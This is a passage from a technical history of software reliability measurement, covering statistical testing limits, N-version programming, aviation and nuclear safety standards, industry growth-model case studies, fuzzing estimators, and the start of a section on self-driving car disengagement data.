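Testers have several ways to check whether a program's output is correct, but each can miss some errors. They can compare the output with that of an older version or of a second program written for the same task, but will miss any mistake that both share. They can sometimes reverse a calculation, for example by squaring a computed square root. They can also check that an output is reasonable, which catches a parcel price of minus 40 euros but not one that is 40 cents too high.

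Errors by the oracle matter more as the program improves. If the oracle detects a fraction c of real failures and wrongly rejects a fraction a of correct outputs, the proportion of tests that it reports as failures is

c · p + a · (1 − p)

For the 90/10 user, p is 0.00109. An oracle that detects 80 per cent of failures and wrongly rejects one correct output in 1,000 would report 1.87 failures per 1,000 calls, and more than half of them would be false alarms. If programmers then removed every fault, the oracle would still report 1 failure per 1,000 calls. A growth model fitted to these reports would show reliability levelling off even while repairs were still reducing failures.

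Programmers usually discover a false alarm when they look for the fault and can't find it. Missed failures are more troublesome because nobody investigates a test that has passed. To estimate how many failures the oracle misses, someone has to check a random sample of the passed tests by a more trustworthy method. With 2 missed failures per 10,000 passed tests, a sample of 1,000 would contain none about 80 per cent of the time.

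## The limit at very high reliability, 1985 to today

Even with the right operational profile and a perfect oracle, the reliability that testing can demonstrate depends on how long the testing lasts. For most software, the limit is the cost of testing, but demonstrating the reliability required of software that controls an airliner would take thousands of years.

### How much a clean record proves

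Suppose a program passes n tests, drawn at random to match real use, without a failure. If each test fails with probability p, the chance of this clean record is

(1 − p)^n ≈ e^(−np)

The larger p is, the less likely the record. The assessor chooses a small probability α and rules out every p that would make the record less likely than α. The values that remain satisfy

p ≤ −ln(α)/n

For 95 per cent confidence, α is 0.05 and −ln(α) is 3.00, so p is below 3/n. For 99 per cent the bound is 4.61/n, and for 99.9 per cent it is 6.91/n. About 4,600 clean tests therefore give 99 per cent confidence that the program fails less than once in 1,000 uses, and showing a failure rate ten times lower takes ten times as many tests. If the program fails and someone repairs it, the count restarts at zero, because the repaired program is a new one.

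Aviation regulators want failure probabilities far below one in 1,000. In 1982 the US Federal Aviation Administration used a probability of 10⁻⁹ to define an "extremely improbable" event, and Miller shows why the figure is reasonable. A thousand aircraft each flying ten hours a day for 30 years accumulate about 100 million hours. At 10⁻⁹ failures per hour, the expected number of failures is 0.1, so the fleet has a 90 per cent chance of having none in that time.

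To show with 99 per cent confidence that a program fails no more than 10⁻⁹ times per hour, testers would need to run it for 4.6 billion hours, or 525,000 years, without a failure. The program would also have to be much better than the requirement to be likely to pass. A program that fails at exactly 10⁻⁹ per hour has only a 1 per cent chance of passing, and one with a tenth of that failure rate has a 63 per cent chance.

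Testing many copies at once helps, but 10,000 copies would still take 52 years. In *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* (a 1991 NASA paper, expanded for a journal in 1993), Butler and Finelli thought that such systems were usually too expensive to test more than ten copies. Faster computers have since made much longer simulated tests possible. But in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), Littlewood and Strigini point out that other doubts then matter more, such as whether the simulator and the oracle are completely trustworthy.

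### Why growth models need even more testing

In practice, a growth model needs more testing, even though it uses data from failures as well as successes. Miller reports Littlewood's observation that, in the data Musa and Okumoto had used for their model, the current time between failures was at best about a hundredth of the total test time. For the more reliable programs, it could be less than a thousandth.

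Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, show the same trend in the testing of a command and control system. They used a growth model to estimate the mean time to the next failure at several points:

| Failures so far | Total test time | Estimated mean time to next failure | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 6,380 | 289 | 22 |
| 70 | 16,186 | 438 | 37 |
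| 100 | 42,015 | 776 | 54 |
| 130 | 74,364 | 1,054 | 70 |

Test time grew nearly twelvefold between the first and last rows, while the estimated time to failure grew less than fourfold. If a program had instead run for all 74,364 units without failing, the 95 per cent lower bound on its mean time to failure would have been about 24,800 units. If test time had to be 100 times the estimated time to failure, demonstrating a billion hours between failures would take 100 billion hours of testing.

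Littlewood and Strigini explain the trend by the fact that faults differ in size and testing finds the large ones first. They stress that a better model would not solve the problem, because the failure record contains too little information. Repairs also add to the testing needed, because the program must run for a long time after a repair before anyone can be confident that the repair hasn't made it worse.

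Butler and Finelli calculated how long it would take to reach a failure rate of 10⁻⁹, using one of Nagel and Skrivan's programs. The program failed on 98 per cent of inputs at first, and a straight line through the logarithms of its failure rates implied that each repair divided the rate by about four. They assumed that the program would process only one input a minute in normal operation and, optimistically, that the pattern would continue, so that programmers would have to remove about 17 faults. Finding the last one would take 22 billion tests on average, or 42 years at a thousand times the normal speed. For Nagel and Skrivan's other five programs, the figure ranged from 19 to 66 years. Real control software may process 10,000 to 100,000 inputs an hour, and if each test took as long as before, finding the last fault would take tens or hundreds of thousands of years.

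### Letting several programs vote

Hardware engineers reach very high reliability by combining less reliable parts. If three computers perform the same calculation and a system accepts the majority answer, the system fails only when at least two of the computers fail together. N-version programming, first proposed in 1978, applies this method to software. Separate teams write programs to the same specification, and the system accepts the majority answer.

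If each of three programs fails with probability p and the failures are independent, the vote is wrong with probability

3p² − 2p³

If p is one in a million, this is about 3 × 10⁻¹², and a system that votes once a second would fail about once every 90 million hours. But if the programs always fail on the same inputs, voting doesn't help, and the system fails about once every 280 hours. The estimate depends almost entirely on the assumption that the programs fail independently.

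*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested this assumption. Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California at Irvine wrote 27 programs to the same specification, for a simple anti-missile system that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. The students could not discuss the work with one another, and each program had to pass its own set of 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a 28th program that had already been through several million tests.

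Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 succeeded on more than 99.9 per cent of the inputs. Butler and Finelli give the average failure rate as 0.0007. But the programs failed together far more often than programs with independent failures would, and on some inputs eight of them failed. If failures were independent at that average rate, the chance of eight programs failing on the same input even once in a million tests would be at most about one in eight trillion. Knight and Leveson rejected the hypothesis of independence at the 99 per cent confidence level.

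Most of the programmers had only a few months of work experience, and critics disputed the experiment, but Butler and Finelli report that other researchers confirmed its conclusion. A mistake shared by all 28 programs would have gone unnoticed, which could only have made them look more independent than they were.

Miller credits Eckhardt and Lee with the theoretical explanation, published in 1985. Some inputs are harder to handle correctly than others. Let h(x) be the probability that a randomly chosen programmer's program fails on input x. Two programmers who never communicate will both fail on x with probability h(x)². Averaged over all inputs, the probability that both fail is

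E[h²] = (E[h])² + Var(h)

Independent failures would give only the first term. The variance is positive whenever some inputs are harder than others, so programs written independently still fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent.

For example, suppose that 1 per cent of inputs are hard, each program fails on 7 per cent of the hard inputs, and no program fails on the rest. The average failure rate is then 0.0007, as in the experiment. Two programs fail together with probability 0.000049, a hundred times the probability if their failures were independent. A vote among three programs fails with probability 0.00014, so it is only five times as reliable as a single program. It would be nearly 500 times as reliable if failures were independent.

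The actual gain in the experiment was similar. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* (Daniels and Tudor, 2022) cites a 1997 analysis by Hatton, which found that voting among three of Knight and Leveson's programs reduced failures by a factor of five to nine on average. This improvement is useful, but it comes from a single experiment and is far smaller than very high reliability requires.

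Voting also doesn't make high reliability easier to demonstrate. For the system to fail less often than 10⁻⁹ per hour, every pair of programs must fail together less often than that, and Miller notes that showing this takes as many tests as before. Butler and Finelli give the example of programs that each fail once in 100,000 hours and fail together once in 10 million hours. A hundred years of testing would probably show no joint failure. An assessor who concluded that the programs were independent would estimate a failure rate of 3 × 10⁻¹⁰ per hour, more than 300 times too low. Experiments can detect dependence between programs, but no feasible experiment can establish that they are independent enough.

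Cost used to discourage people from writing several versions of a program. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) reports that language models have made programs so much cheaper to write that people have begun experimenting with many versions written from one specification. The problem that Eckhardt and Lee described remains, because lower costs don't make the hard inputs any easier.

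### What regulators did

Aviation regulators kept the 10⁻⁹ target for aircraft systems but did not apply it to software. Numerical limits on software errors were considered for DO-178A, the 1985 guideline for airborne software, but rejected because "currently available methods do not yield results in which confidence can be placed" at the necessary level. Developers must instead meet objectives for how they build and check the software. DO-178C, the 2011 edition, keeps this position and states that meeting the objectives for a given level of software does not imply a failure rate.

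Littlewood and Strigini thought in 1993 that this fell far short of the assurance needed. Daniels and Tudor, who work in the industry, think the safety record has since vindicated it. In nearly 30 years, no passenger aircraft had been lost because software developed under DO-178B or DO-178C failed to implement its requirements correctly.

That is good evidence that the process works, but it doesn't establish a failure rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour. Daniels and Tudor count about 27,000 commercial jets in service. At Miller's rate of use, the fleet flies roughly 90 million hours a year, so it would need 33 years to accumulate the 3 billion failure-free hours required for 95 per cent confidence, assuming every jet ran the same software. The record also leaves out accidents in which the software met its requirements but the requirements were wrong. Daniels and Tudor put the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes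 of 2018 and 2019 in this category, although these were also failures if a failure means not delivering the required service.

IEC 61508, the general standard for safety-related electronic systems, defines four safety integrity levels. Annex D of its seventh part, which is for guidance only, lists how much failure-free history would justify using existing software at each level. According to *Some Practical Issues in Statistically Evaluating Critical Software* (Ladkin, 2015), the standard sets numerical requirements for complete safety functions and for random hardware failures, but none explicitly for software.

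The table gives the history needed for 99 per cent confidence in continuously running software, according to the 2010 edition and to Ladkin:

| Level | Dangerous failures per hour | Annex D: clean hours | Ladkin: clean hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 46 million | 4.6 million |
| 3 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 460 million | 46 million |
| 4 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | 4.6 billion | 460 million |

Both columns follow from the 4.61/n bound. Annex D requires enough history to demonstrate the lowest failure rate in each band, while Ladkin requires only enough to demonstrate the highest rate allowed. In Daniels and Tudor's reproduction, the annex requires 460,000 hours for level 1 at 99 per cent confidence but 3 million at 95 per cent. Greater confidence can't require less evidence, so the first figure is almost certainly a misprint for 4.6 million.

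Failure-free hours support the bound only if its assumptions hold. Ladkin describes software whose developers assured the assessors that it did not depend on GPS signals. The assessors switched on a GPS jammer, and the software soon stopped working properly. No amount of operating history gathered without interference would have revealed this dependence. Daniels and Tudor imagine a program that mishandles 29 February. If it had started on 1 March 2016, it would have run for 35,040 hours without a failure by the end of 28 February 2020 and failed the next day.

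Daniels and Tudor conclude from such cases that the statistical approach is flawed for most software. But the leap-year program doesn't refute the formula, because four years without a leap day are not a representative sample of dates. Their examples do show how hard it is to know whether a sample is representative. Annex D recommends its method particularly for operating systems, but Ladkin considers this nearly infeasible, since an operating system's behaviour depends on everything that has happened since it started. He finds the method much better suited to software that returns to a known state after every use, as some reactor protection systems do.

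The Sizewell B nuclear power station in Britain had such a system. Its designers originally required the protection software to fail no more than once in 10,000 demands, as Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues recount in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*. When experts could not agree that the evidence supported this figure, engineers reviewed the whole plant's safety case and found that one in 1,000 would be enough, partly because a simpler hardware system provided a backup. The regulators accepted the weaker figure, and statistical testing after the plant was licensed supported it with high confidence.

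### A worst-case bound from the number of faults

A growth model gives a best estimate of future reliability, but a safety assessor may prefer a limit that the failure rate should not exceed. Bishop and Bloomfield derived such a limit in 1996 in *A Conservative Theory for Long Term Reliability Growth Prediction*. They assumed, as in Miller's general model, that each fault has its own failure rate and that programmers remove it the first time it causes a failure.

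As in that model, the expected contribution of a fault with rate λ to the failure rate after t hours of use is

λ · e^(−λt)

A fault with a very high rate will almost certainly be gone by then, and one with a very low rate hardly matters. To find the worst case in between, set the slope with respect to λ to zero:

(1 − λt) · e^(−λt) = 0

The worst rate is therefore λ = 1/t, and such a fault contributes 1/(et), where e is about 2.718. No fault can contribute more, so a program that began with N faults has an expected failure rate of at most

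N/(et)

With 30 faults and 10,000 hours of use, the bound is 0.0011 failures per hour, or about one failure every 900 hours. The assessor can calculate it without knowing how large the faults are or recording any failure times.

The bound also means that the ratio of test time to time between failures, which Littlewood and Strigini calculated, can't exceed N/e. Taken at face value, their final ratio of 70 implies that the program started with at least 190 faults. The bound is exact only if every fault has the worst possible rate, which is unlikely. If the rates are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale over five orders of magnitude, the bound is about four times too high.

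The bound requires a stable pattern of use, repairs that work and an estimate of N from outside the failure record, for example from the size of the program. Bishop and Bloomfield argue that it tolerates some violations of these conditions. If programmers need d failures to diagnose each fault, the bound becomes Nd/(et). A fault introduced by a bad repair has its own limit, which starts when the repair is made, so its effect shrinks over time. Doubling the estimate of N only doubles the bound.

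Bishop and Bloomfield compared the bound with several failure records. In an experiment with three programs that contained 31 faults between them, most times to failure were longer than the bound predicted, and the only one far below it was caused by a bad repair. The bound roughly matched the long-term trend but held less consistently for System 1 in Musa's collection and for a telephone switch, where patterns of use may have changed. Because they set N for these field records at about one and a half times the number of faults already found, the comparison shows that the bound has a plausible shape, but not that someone could have calculated it correctly in advance.

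It doesn't bring 10⁻⁹ within reach either. A program that began with one fault would need 370 million hours of use before its bound fell that low, and one that began with 100 would need 37 billion hours.

### Conservative Bayesian inference

Assessors usually know more about a program than its test results. They may know that it is simple, that skilled people wrote it and that someone has proved parts of it correct. Bayesian methods express this knowledge as a prior probability distribution for p and combine it with the test results. But experts can rarely specify a whole distribution, and an arbitrary choice of its shape can determine the answer.

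At Sizewell B, some of the reasoning seemed to be that if experts were fairly confident in one failure per 10,000 demands, then one in 1,000 was a safe figure to use. Bishop and colleagues worked out in 2011 when this is justified. They ask the expert for a single statement, that p is at most y with confidence 1 − x, and then assume the worst distribution consistent with it. Before any testing, this puts probability 1 − x on p = y and probability x on p = 1, a program that always fails. The probability of failure on the next demand is then

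x + y − xy

This is a very demanding standard. To use the figure of one in 1,000, the expert would have to be 99.91 per cent confident that p is below one in 10,000.

Some failure-free testing greatly reduces the worst-case probability of failure, because it rules out a program that always fails. Suppose an expert is 99 per cent confident that p is at most 0.0005. Before testing, the worst-case probability of failure is 0.0105. After only 50 demands without a failure, it is 0.00057. In the worst case, the expert's 1 per cent doubt now falls on a p of about 1/50, which is high enough to matter but low enough for the program to have a fair chance of passing all 50 tests. Bishop and Bloomfield's bound uses the same reasoning.

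But the worst-case figure never falls below 0.0005, however many tests the program passes, because the expert has not said how p is distributed below that value. Bishop and colleagues remove this floor by also asking the expert for the probability that the program has no faults. They think experts may find this easier to judge than a tiny failure rate, since a simple design or a formal proof is evidence that a program has no faults, not that it fails once in a billion hours.

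Their formula for this case can understate the worst case, because it places the belief in a small but non-zero p at 0.0005. After 10,000 demands without a failure, a p near 0.0001 is a worse possibility, because a system with that p is much more likely to have passed the tests. If the expert gives a 90 per cent probability to perfection and 9 per cent to a p between zero and 0.0005, the true worst case is about 3.6 failures per million demands, roughly ten times the formula's figure.

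Much less testing is needed if an expert already believes that a program is probably perfect. If the expert is 99 per cent sure of this and assumes nothing else about the program, about 3.7 million failure-free tests bring the worst-case probability of failure down to 10⁻⁹. If the expert is only 90 per cent sure, it takes about 39 million. Miller had found a similar result in 1988 for a program with a 99 per cent chance of being perfect and a 1 per cent chance of failing, on average, once in a million runs. That program would need about 2.3 million failure-free tests to reach the same figure.

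Miller was unimpressed because the result depends mostly on the prior belief. The program needs no testing at all if the expert's initial belief is strong enough, but it needs millions of tests if that belief falls slightly short. The 99 per cent also needs evidence to support it. A long record of similar programs developed in the same way could provide that evidence, but Littlewood and Strigini complained in 2011 that nobody was collecting it, or even recording how often a "proved" property later turned out to be false.

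## What happened when industry used the models, 1990 to 2025

Most commercial software doesn't need a failure rate as low as one in a billion hours. A company usually wants to know whether a release is ready and how many problems customers will report. Growth models seem better suited to these questions, and many organisations tried them, but few published both a forecast and the actual outcome.

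### AT&T and the Space Shuttle

AT&T was applying Musa and Okumoto's model to telephone switches by 1988. *Using Software Reliability Models to Predict Field Failure Rates* (1988) describes research on systems with several million lines of code. The research was meant to show whether the software was ready and how much customer support it would need. In May 1991 AT&T approved software reliability engineering as a "best current practice". According to Musa, in *Software reliability-engineered testing*, approval typically required eight to ten projects with documented benefits far above their costs, and two boards of senior managers had to review the practice. Only five of the 30 practices proposed that year were approved.

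This is good evidence that managers found the method worth paying for, but it doesn't show that the forecasts were accurate. A project can gain from testing its most-used functions first even if its growth model predicts badly. The gains on AT&T's Definity switch call for the same caution, because *A software reliability engineering success story* (Jensen, 1995) lists incremental development among the other changes made on that project.

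IBM's Federal Systems Division developed the flight software for NASA's Space Shuttle and collected data specifically for statistical analysis, according to the National Academies' *Statistical Software Engineering* (1996). *Applying reliability models to the space shuttle* (Schneidewind and Keller, 1992) describes how a team evaluated many models on this software and favoured Schneidewind's own. That model's forecasts from six dates between 1986 and 1989 were about 15 per cent below the actual average time between failures, so they were cautious.

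Schneidewind's model uses the same exponential curve as Goel and Okumoto's, but it can leave out the oldest failures when fitting the curve, because early versions of a program may say little about the current one. The user tries each possible starting date and keeps the one with the smallest squared error. Schneidewind (1997), in *Reliability Modeling for Safety-Critical Software*, tested it on four versions of the flight software. The forecasts date from after 18 or 20 intervals of running, each of 30 days:

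| Version | Failures so far | Further failures forecast | Further failures reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7 | 4.8 | none |
| B | 12 | 1.0 | 1 |
| C | 11 | 1.9 | 2 |
| D | 10 | 7.4 | 4 |

Schneidewind compared 18 predictions with outcomes and found an average error of 23 per cent. That average makes the predictions look somewhat more accurate than they were. They came from only four versions, and some appear twice in slightly different forms. Others forecast the total number of failures, which includes those already seen. For version D, the forecast of further failures was 84 per cent too high, but that of the total was only 24 per cent too high. Forecasts of the time to the next failure also varied in accuracy. For D the model predicted 6.4 intervals and the failure came after 6.2, while for C it predicted 4.2 and the failure came after 7.6.

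Schneidewind proposed two conditions for flying a version of the software: the expected number of remaining failures must be below one, and the expected time to the next failure must exceed the length of the mission. Version A easily met the second condition but not the first, and the model implied that it needed another 34 intervals of testing, or nearly three years. Testing for that long was conceivable because NASA and its contractors ran the software continuously for years in test facilities and astronaut training. Schneidewind listed the models as one tool among several and thought that experience and judgement were perhaps the most important.

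### Tandem's four releases

The fullest commercial study comes from Tandem, which made computers for businesses that could not afford interruptions. Wood (1996), in *Software Reliability Growth Models*, applied nine models to parts of four releases over about four years. To protect confidential data, Wood rescaled the figures so that testing of Release 1 found exactly 100 faults in 10,000 hours. The study counted only faults that caused serious problems. It forecast how many remained at the end of testing and compared this with the number found in the first year after release. These are the results for the Goel-Okumoto model:

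| Release | Faults found in testing | Remaining faults forecast | Faults found in first year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 33 | 34 |
| 2 | 120 | 64 | 8 |
| 3 | 61 | 23 | 20 |
| 4 | 42 | 10 | 9 |
| 2 and 3 combined | 181 | 33 | 28 |

Three of the four individual forecasts were close, but the one for Release 2 was eight times too high. Release 2 was a preliminary version that very few customers used, and Release 3 was similar but had some new functions. Wood therefore treated them as a single release that received new code partway through testing. He fitted one curve to the failures before the new code arrived and another to those after it, then recalculated the failure times as if the new code had been there from the start. With more faults present from the start, the same failures would have occurred sooner. A single curve fitted to the adjusted times gave the forecast of 33.

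Wood's summary of the study gives the combined forecast and leaves out the failed one. He defends the adjustment by saying that the differences between releases were already evident during testing. But he also writes that he examined Release 2 in detail because its forecast had been much too high, so the combined result is weaker evidence than the other three. The failed forecast may still have been right about the program, because with so few customers, most of 64 remaining faults could have gone unnoticed for a year.

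The forecasts depended heavily on the choice of model. Release 1 had 34 faults left to find when testing ended, and the nine models gave these forecasts:

| Model | Remaining faults forecast |
|---|---|
| Goel-Okumoto, and two variants with the same result | 33 |
| Goel-Okumoto, S-shaped version | 2 |
| Yamada Rayleigh | 11 |
| Gompertz | 12 |
| Musa-Okumoto | 60 |
| Yamada exponential | 113 |
| Pareto, based on Littlewood's work | 362 |

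The three lowest forecasts come from S-shaped models, which assume that testers find faults slowly at first, then faster, then slowly again, but Tandem's data had no slow start. The figure for Musa and Okumoto's model is partly artificial, because the model has no total number of faults, so Wood had to choose a cut-off time. The highest forecast comes from a model that gives faults unequal rates, an assumption the NASA experiments had supported. It may have failed here because it also counts faults so rare that no customer would encounter them in a year.

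The forecasts also depended on the fitting method. Wood usually chose the curve that minimised the squared differences from the cumulative fault counts. Maximum likelihood, applied to the same model and data, gave 22 remaining faults for Release 1 instead of 33. For Release 4 it gave 20 instead of 10, with a confidence interval roughly three times as wide as the forecast.

The results supported Musa's case for measuring processor time. With calendar time, the model produced no forecast for Release 4 until week 15. Its first forecast was 457 total faults, which fell to 85 by the last week. With processor time, the forecast in the last week was 52, and the true total was 51. Counting test cases also worked badly, because testers ran many short automated tests early on.

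A manager could not have relied on the forecasts until late in testing. In week 8 of the 12-week test of Release 3, with 71 per cent of the test hours used, the model predicted 109 remaining faults. Testers and customers later found 27. The forecast dropped to 50, 34, 27 and 23 over the next four weeks. Wood considered a forecast stable if the predicted total changed by no more than 10 per cent from week to week, and forecasts usually became stable about 60 per cent of the way through the test.

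Wood acknowledged that the models' assumptions did not fully hold at Tandem. Repairs introduced new faults, new code arrived throughout testing, and customers ran so many configurations that an operational profile was hard to define. He forecast the number of faults instead of a failure rate because he saw no good way to convert hours of testing into hours of customer use. The study therefore supports using growth models to plan customer support and inform release decisions, but not to measure reliability.

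### Limited adoption and the 2015 panel

Historians and practitioners disagree about how far the methods spread. Cusick, who had used them since 1992, described software reliability engineering as widely used. Vallée (2025), in *Quantification of software reliability*, calls the results in industry mixed. She names AT&T, Lucent, IBM, Raytheon and NASA among the adopters, but says industry as a whole had not adopted the models as widely as it should have.

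In 2015, a National Research Council panel advising the US Department of Defense on weapons and other military systems found "at best, limited use" for growth models. Its main reason was that repairs introduce new defects. It also objected that the models depend on time, although reliability varies with the pattern of use, and that they leave out the environment and the hardware. The panel noted that the failure rate can usually be measured reliably only once the system is in operation, which is too late to correct the system affordably.

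Engineers had raised most of these objections before, and some apply less to models that allow for imperfect repair or to tests that follow an operational profile. The panel argued from how software is developed and did not compare past forecasts with outcomes. Its verdict is therefore compatible with Tandem's results, which came from a stable organisation with a consistent testing process and years of its own data.

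The panel also raised a more recent difficulty, which is that many developers work until the software passes every automated test. A growth model can't be usefully fitted to a record with no failures. The panel suggested models designed for failure-free testing, but these need tests that represent actual use. A team might run the same 5,000 tests every night for a year without a failure, and the 1.8 million successes would still cover only 5,000 situations, all chosen by the developers. Wood had noticed this at Tandem, where old tests lost their value because programmers had already removed the faults those tests could reveal.

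### When new code never stops arriving

The early models assumed that programmers finished the program before testers began measuring it. Many teams now add features and release software every two weeks or more often, so they create new faults while removing old ones.

Suppose a team works in two-week sprints. In each sprint it adds a feature with 20 faults, then finds and repairs half of all the faults present. It will find 10, 15, 17.5 and 18.75 faults on average in the first four sprints. Someone who fitted a growth model to these totals would conclude that the program is getting worse and that the number of faults is infinite, even though each feature is improving quickly. The first feature yields 10 faults, then 5, 2.5 and 1.25.

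van Driel, Bikker and Tijink (2020), in *System Software Reliability*, built a model on this idea for a lighting company. They gave each feature its own version of the Jelinski-Moranda model, starting when the feature was finished, and added the results together. A Bayesian method let features share information, which they say ended the problem of estimates that fail to settle on a value. They applied it to about 10,000 problem reports from eight projects. For one project it forecast 1.4 serious reports over the next ten sprints, and for another 19.3, give or take 9.7.

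Nobody has yet shown that these forecasts are accurate. All eight projects were still in development, and van Driel and colleagues wrote that the method's strength still had to be proven against field data. They also assumed that the amount of testing was similar in every sprint, and they did not model customers' use. In nearly every project, the number of reports expected over ten sprints is about five times the number expected in the next one, for serious and minor problems alike. This implies that reports decline by about 17 per cent per sprint. Eight projects would be unlikely to share one rate, so it may come more from the model's common assumptions than from each project's data.

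The method also covers only features that already exist. To forecast the reliability of next year's version, a team would need to predict how much code it will write and how many faults that code will contain.

### Predicting faults from the code

The 2015 panel preferred models that use properties of the code and its development, which engineers can measure before anyone sees a failure. These properties include code churn (the number of lines added, changed or deleted over some period) and complexity, which engineers often measure by counting the independent paths through a piece of code. They also include how strongly the parts of a program depend on one another, how many faults each part has had before, and how the developers are organised.

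A common way to combine such measures is logistic regression. If X₁ and X₂ are two of them, the probability that a module contains a fault is

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−(c + a₁X₁ + a₂X₂)))

The analyst estimates c, a₁ and a₂ from earlier modules whose faults are known. For example, suppose the only measure is churn, in hundreds of changed lines, with c = −3 and a₁ = 0.5. An unchanged module then has a 5 per cent chance of containing a fault, and one with 400 changed lines has a 27 per cent chance.

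The National Research Council cites many encouraging results. At Nortel, a model based on collaboration between developers identified 20 per cent of the files, and these contained 58 per cent of the failures. In studies of Windows, measures of Microsoft's organisation predicted failures better than any other measures tested. In a telephone system with over 38,000 procedures, a model built on one release misclassified about 20 per cent of the modules in the next, with similar error rates for fault-prone and sound modules.

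A model with an error rate of 20 per cent can still produce many false alarms. If 100 of 1,000 modules are fault-prone, it will flag 80 of them along with 180 sound modules, so fewer than a third of the flagged modules will be fault-prone. That may be good enough to help a team decide what to inspect first. The flags don't measure how often the program will fail for a user, because a module with many faults may run only once a year. The panel also declined to assume that any study's results would hold outside the environment where it was done. It advised the department to require such models only once it was clear which ones applied broadly.

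Derek Jones is sceptical of this approach too. In Shape of Code's *Call graph neighbourhood and fault prediction* (2026), he writes that users generate the fault reports, and that it is extremely hard to find out how many users a program has or what they do with it. He thinks this makes reliable fault prediction almost impossible. Many studies also label a function as faulty if programmers changed it to fix a reported problem. As Frankl and colleagues pointed out, a different programmer might have fixed the same problem elsewhere in the code.

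Some companies put more weight on what happens after release. In *Customer Quality Improvement of Software Systems*, Hackbarth, Mockus and colleagues describe how Avaya, which makes business telephone systems, measures quality by the serious defects customers report. A second index tracks how well developers follow practices for removing errors. Avaya can check its development measures against the customer reports, but only after customers have met the problems.

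### Many models and little data

Researchers kept producing growth models throughout this period. Shape of Code counts 18 in a 1987 textbook by Musa, Iannino and Okumoto, and reproduces a list of 16 from a 2021 paper. Researchers can easily justify a small change to an existing model if it fits a few old records slightly better.

Companies rarely release failure data, which can embarrass them. Wood hoped that other companies would copy his method of rescaling confidential figures. Researchers who predicted faults from code had the same problem, and *Retrospective* (2025) recounts an attempt to solve it. After a conversation in 2004, Jelber Sayyad and a colleague set up the PROMISE project to get authors to publish their data with their papers. In 2006 the software researcher Lionel Briand predicted that the project would fail because "no one will give you data".

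Jones reviewed the reliability literature in February 2025 and found no model good enough to estimate the chance that a program will fail during one hour of operation. He concluded in Shape of Code that nothing better than a worst-case model existed and that the problem might have no solution. He observed that the papers rarely discussed whether tests resembled how customers use the software. Managers want testers to find as many faults as possible at the lowest cost, and imitating customers is probably a lower priority. He also thought the field might have produced a practical model if more people had known about Nagel and Skrivan's experiments, which appeared in a NASA report that its authors did little to promote.

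Wood's results were more favourable. He found that the simple Goel-Okumoto model gave the most stable and accurate forecasts at Tandem, and that weekly totals were detailed enough. Littlewood, too, favoured checking several existing models over inventing more.

Jones and the defenders are partly answering different questions. Jones wanted a model that gives the probability of failure for software in general. A company deciding how many support engineers to hire needs only a rough count for its next release, and can adjust its method using earlier releases. Tandem's experience shows that this use can work. But Wood had to change his procedure for three of the four releases, so even there, using the model required an experienced analyst who knew how each test had gone.

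### Faults as undiscovered species

A newer approach avoids choosing a growth curve. It borrows from ecology, where a biologist who has caught thousands of insects estimates how likely the next one is to belong to a new species. Jones's review mentions a related problem, the search for oil fields of unknown sizes, as a possible source of better methods.

In 2018 the computer scientist Marcel Böhme applied the ecological version to fuzzing, in which a tool runs a program on huge numbers of automatically generated inputs and watches for crashes. Each input is like a captured insect, and each distinct fault is like a species. If f₁ is the number of faults that have appeared exactly once in n inputs, the estimated probability that the next input will reveal a new fault is

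f₁ / n

This is the Good-Turing estimator, named after the statistician I. J. Good and Alan Turing. To see why it works, let q_i be the probability that an input triggers fault i. The chance that n inputs all miss this fault and the next one triggers it is q_i(1 − q_i)^n. The chance that exactly one of the n inputs triggers it is n · q_i(1 − q_i)^(n−1). Dividing the second expression by n gives almost exactly the first, whatever q_i is, and the same is true of their sums over all the faults.

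If a million inputs have exposed 14 faults, three of them only once, the Good-Turing estimate of the chance that the next input exposes a new fault is three in a million. If programmers then repaired all 14 without introducing others, this would also be the estimated probability that the repaired program fails on such an input. The growth models needed an assumption about the pattern of fault rates to estimate that probability. The Good-Turing estimator instead uses counts of how often each fault has appeared, so testers must leave faults in place long enough to see them again, or put them back as Nagel and Skrivan did.

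A count of three is too small to give a precise estimate, and if f₁ is zero the formula gives a failure probability of zero, which no finite test can justify. The estimate also applies only to the fuzzer's inputs, which may be nothing like what users enter. It assumes that inputs keep coming from the same distribution, but many fuzzers build new inputs from earlier ones that reached unfamiliar code. A lucky input can give the fuzzer access to a part of the program it had almost never reached. The chance of finding a new fault then rises, even though nothing in the earlier record indicates the change.

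Böhme and Brandon Falk reported a related result in 2020. With twice as many machines, a fuzzer finds the same bugs in about half the time, but finding linearly more bugs in a fixed time requires exponentially more machines. This is expected if fault rates fall geometrically, as they roughly did in the NASA experiments.

Fuzzing could also supply the failure records that reliability research has lacked, since it runs the same program millions of times at little cost. Jones was optimistic about this in his 2025 exchange with Littlewood. But when he asked fuzzing researchers for their data, he found that they had recorded little of what he needed, because they were trying to build better fuzzers rather than measure reliability.

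## Reliability methods applied to AI systems, 2016 to 2026

Companies rarely publish failure data about their software, but those that test self-driving cars on California's public roads report disengagements, when a car leaves autonomous mode and a human takes over. They also record mileage, so statisticians could calculate a disengagement rate and fit growth models to data from an AI system, much as they had with telephone switches. Similar work on language models began later and has had much less field data.

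### Disengagements per mile

Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, describe a 2022 study by Min and colleagues that fitted several growth curves, including Musa and Okumoto's, to the records of individual vehicles. It found reliability growth for some manufacturers. Pan and his co-authors then applied a simpler model to 479 disengagements by Waymo, Cruise, Pony AI and Zoox between December 2017 and November 2019. If a company's cars drive x miles in month t, the model expects this number of disengagements:

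x · e^(α + βt)

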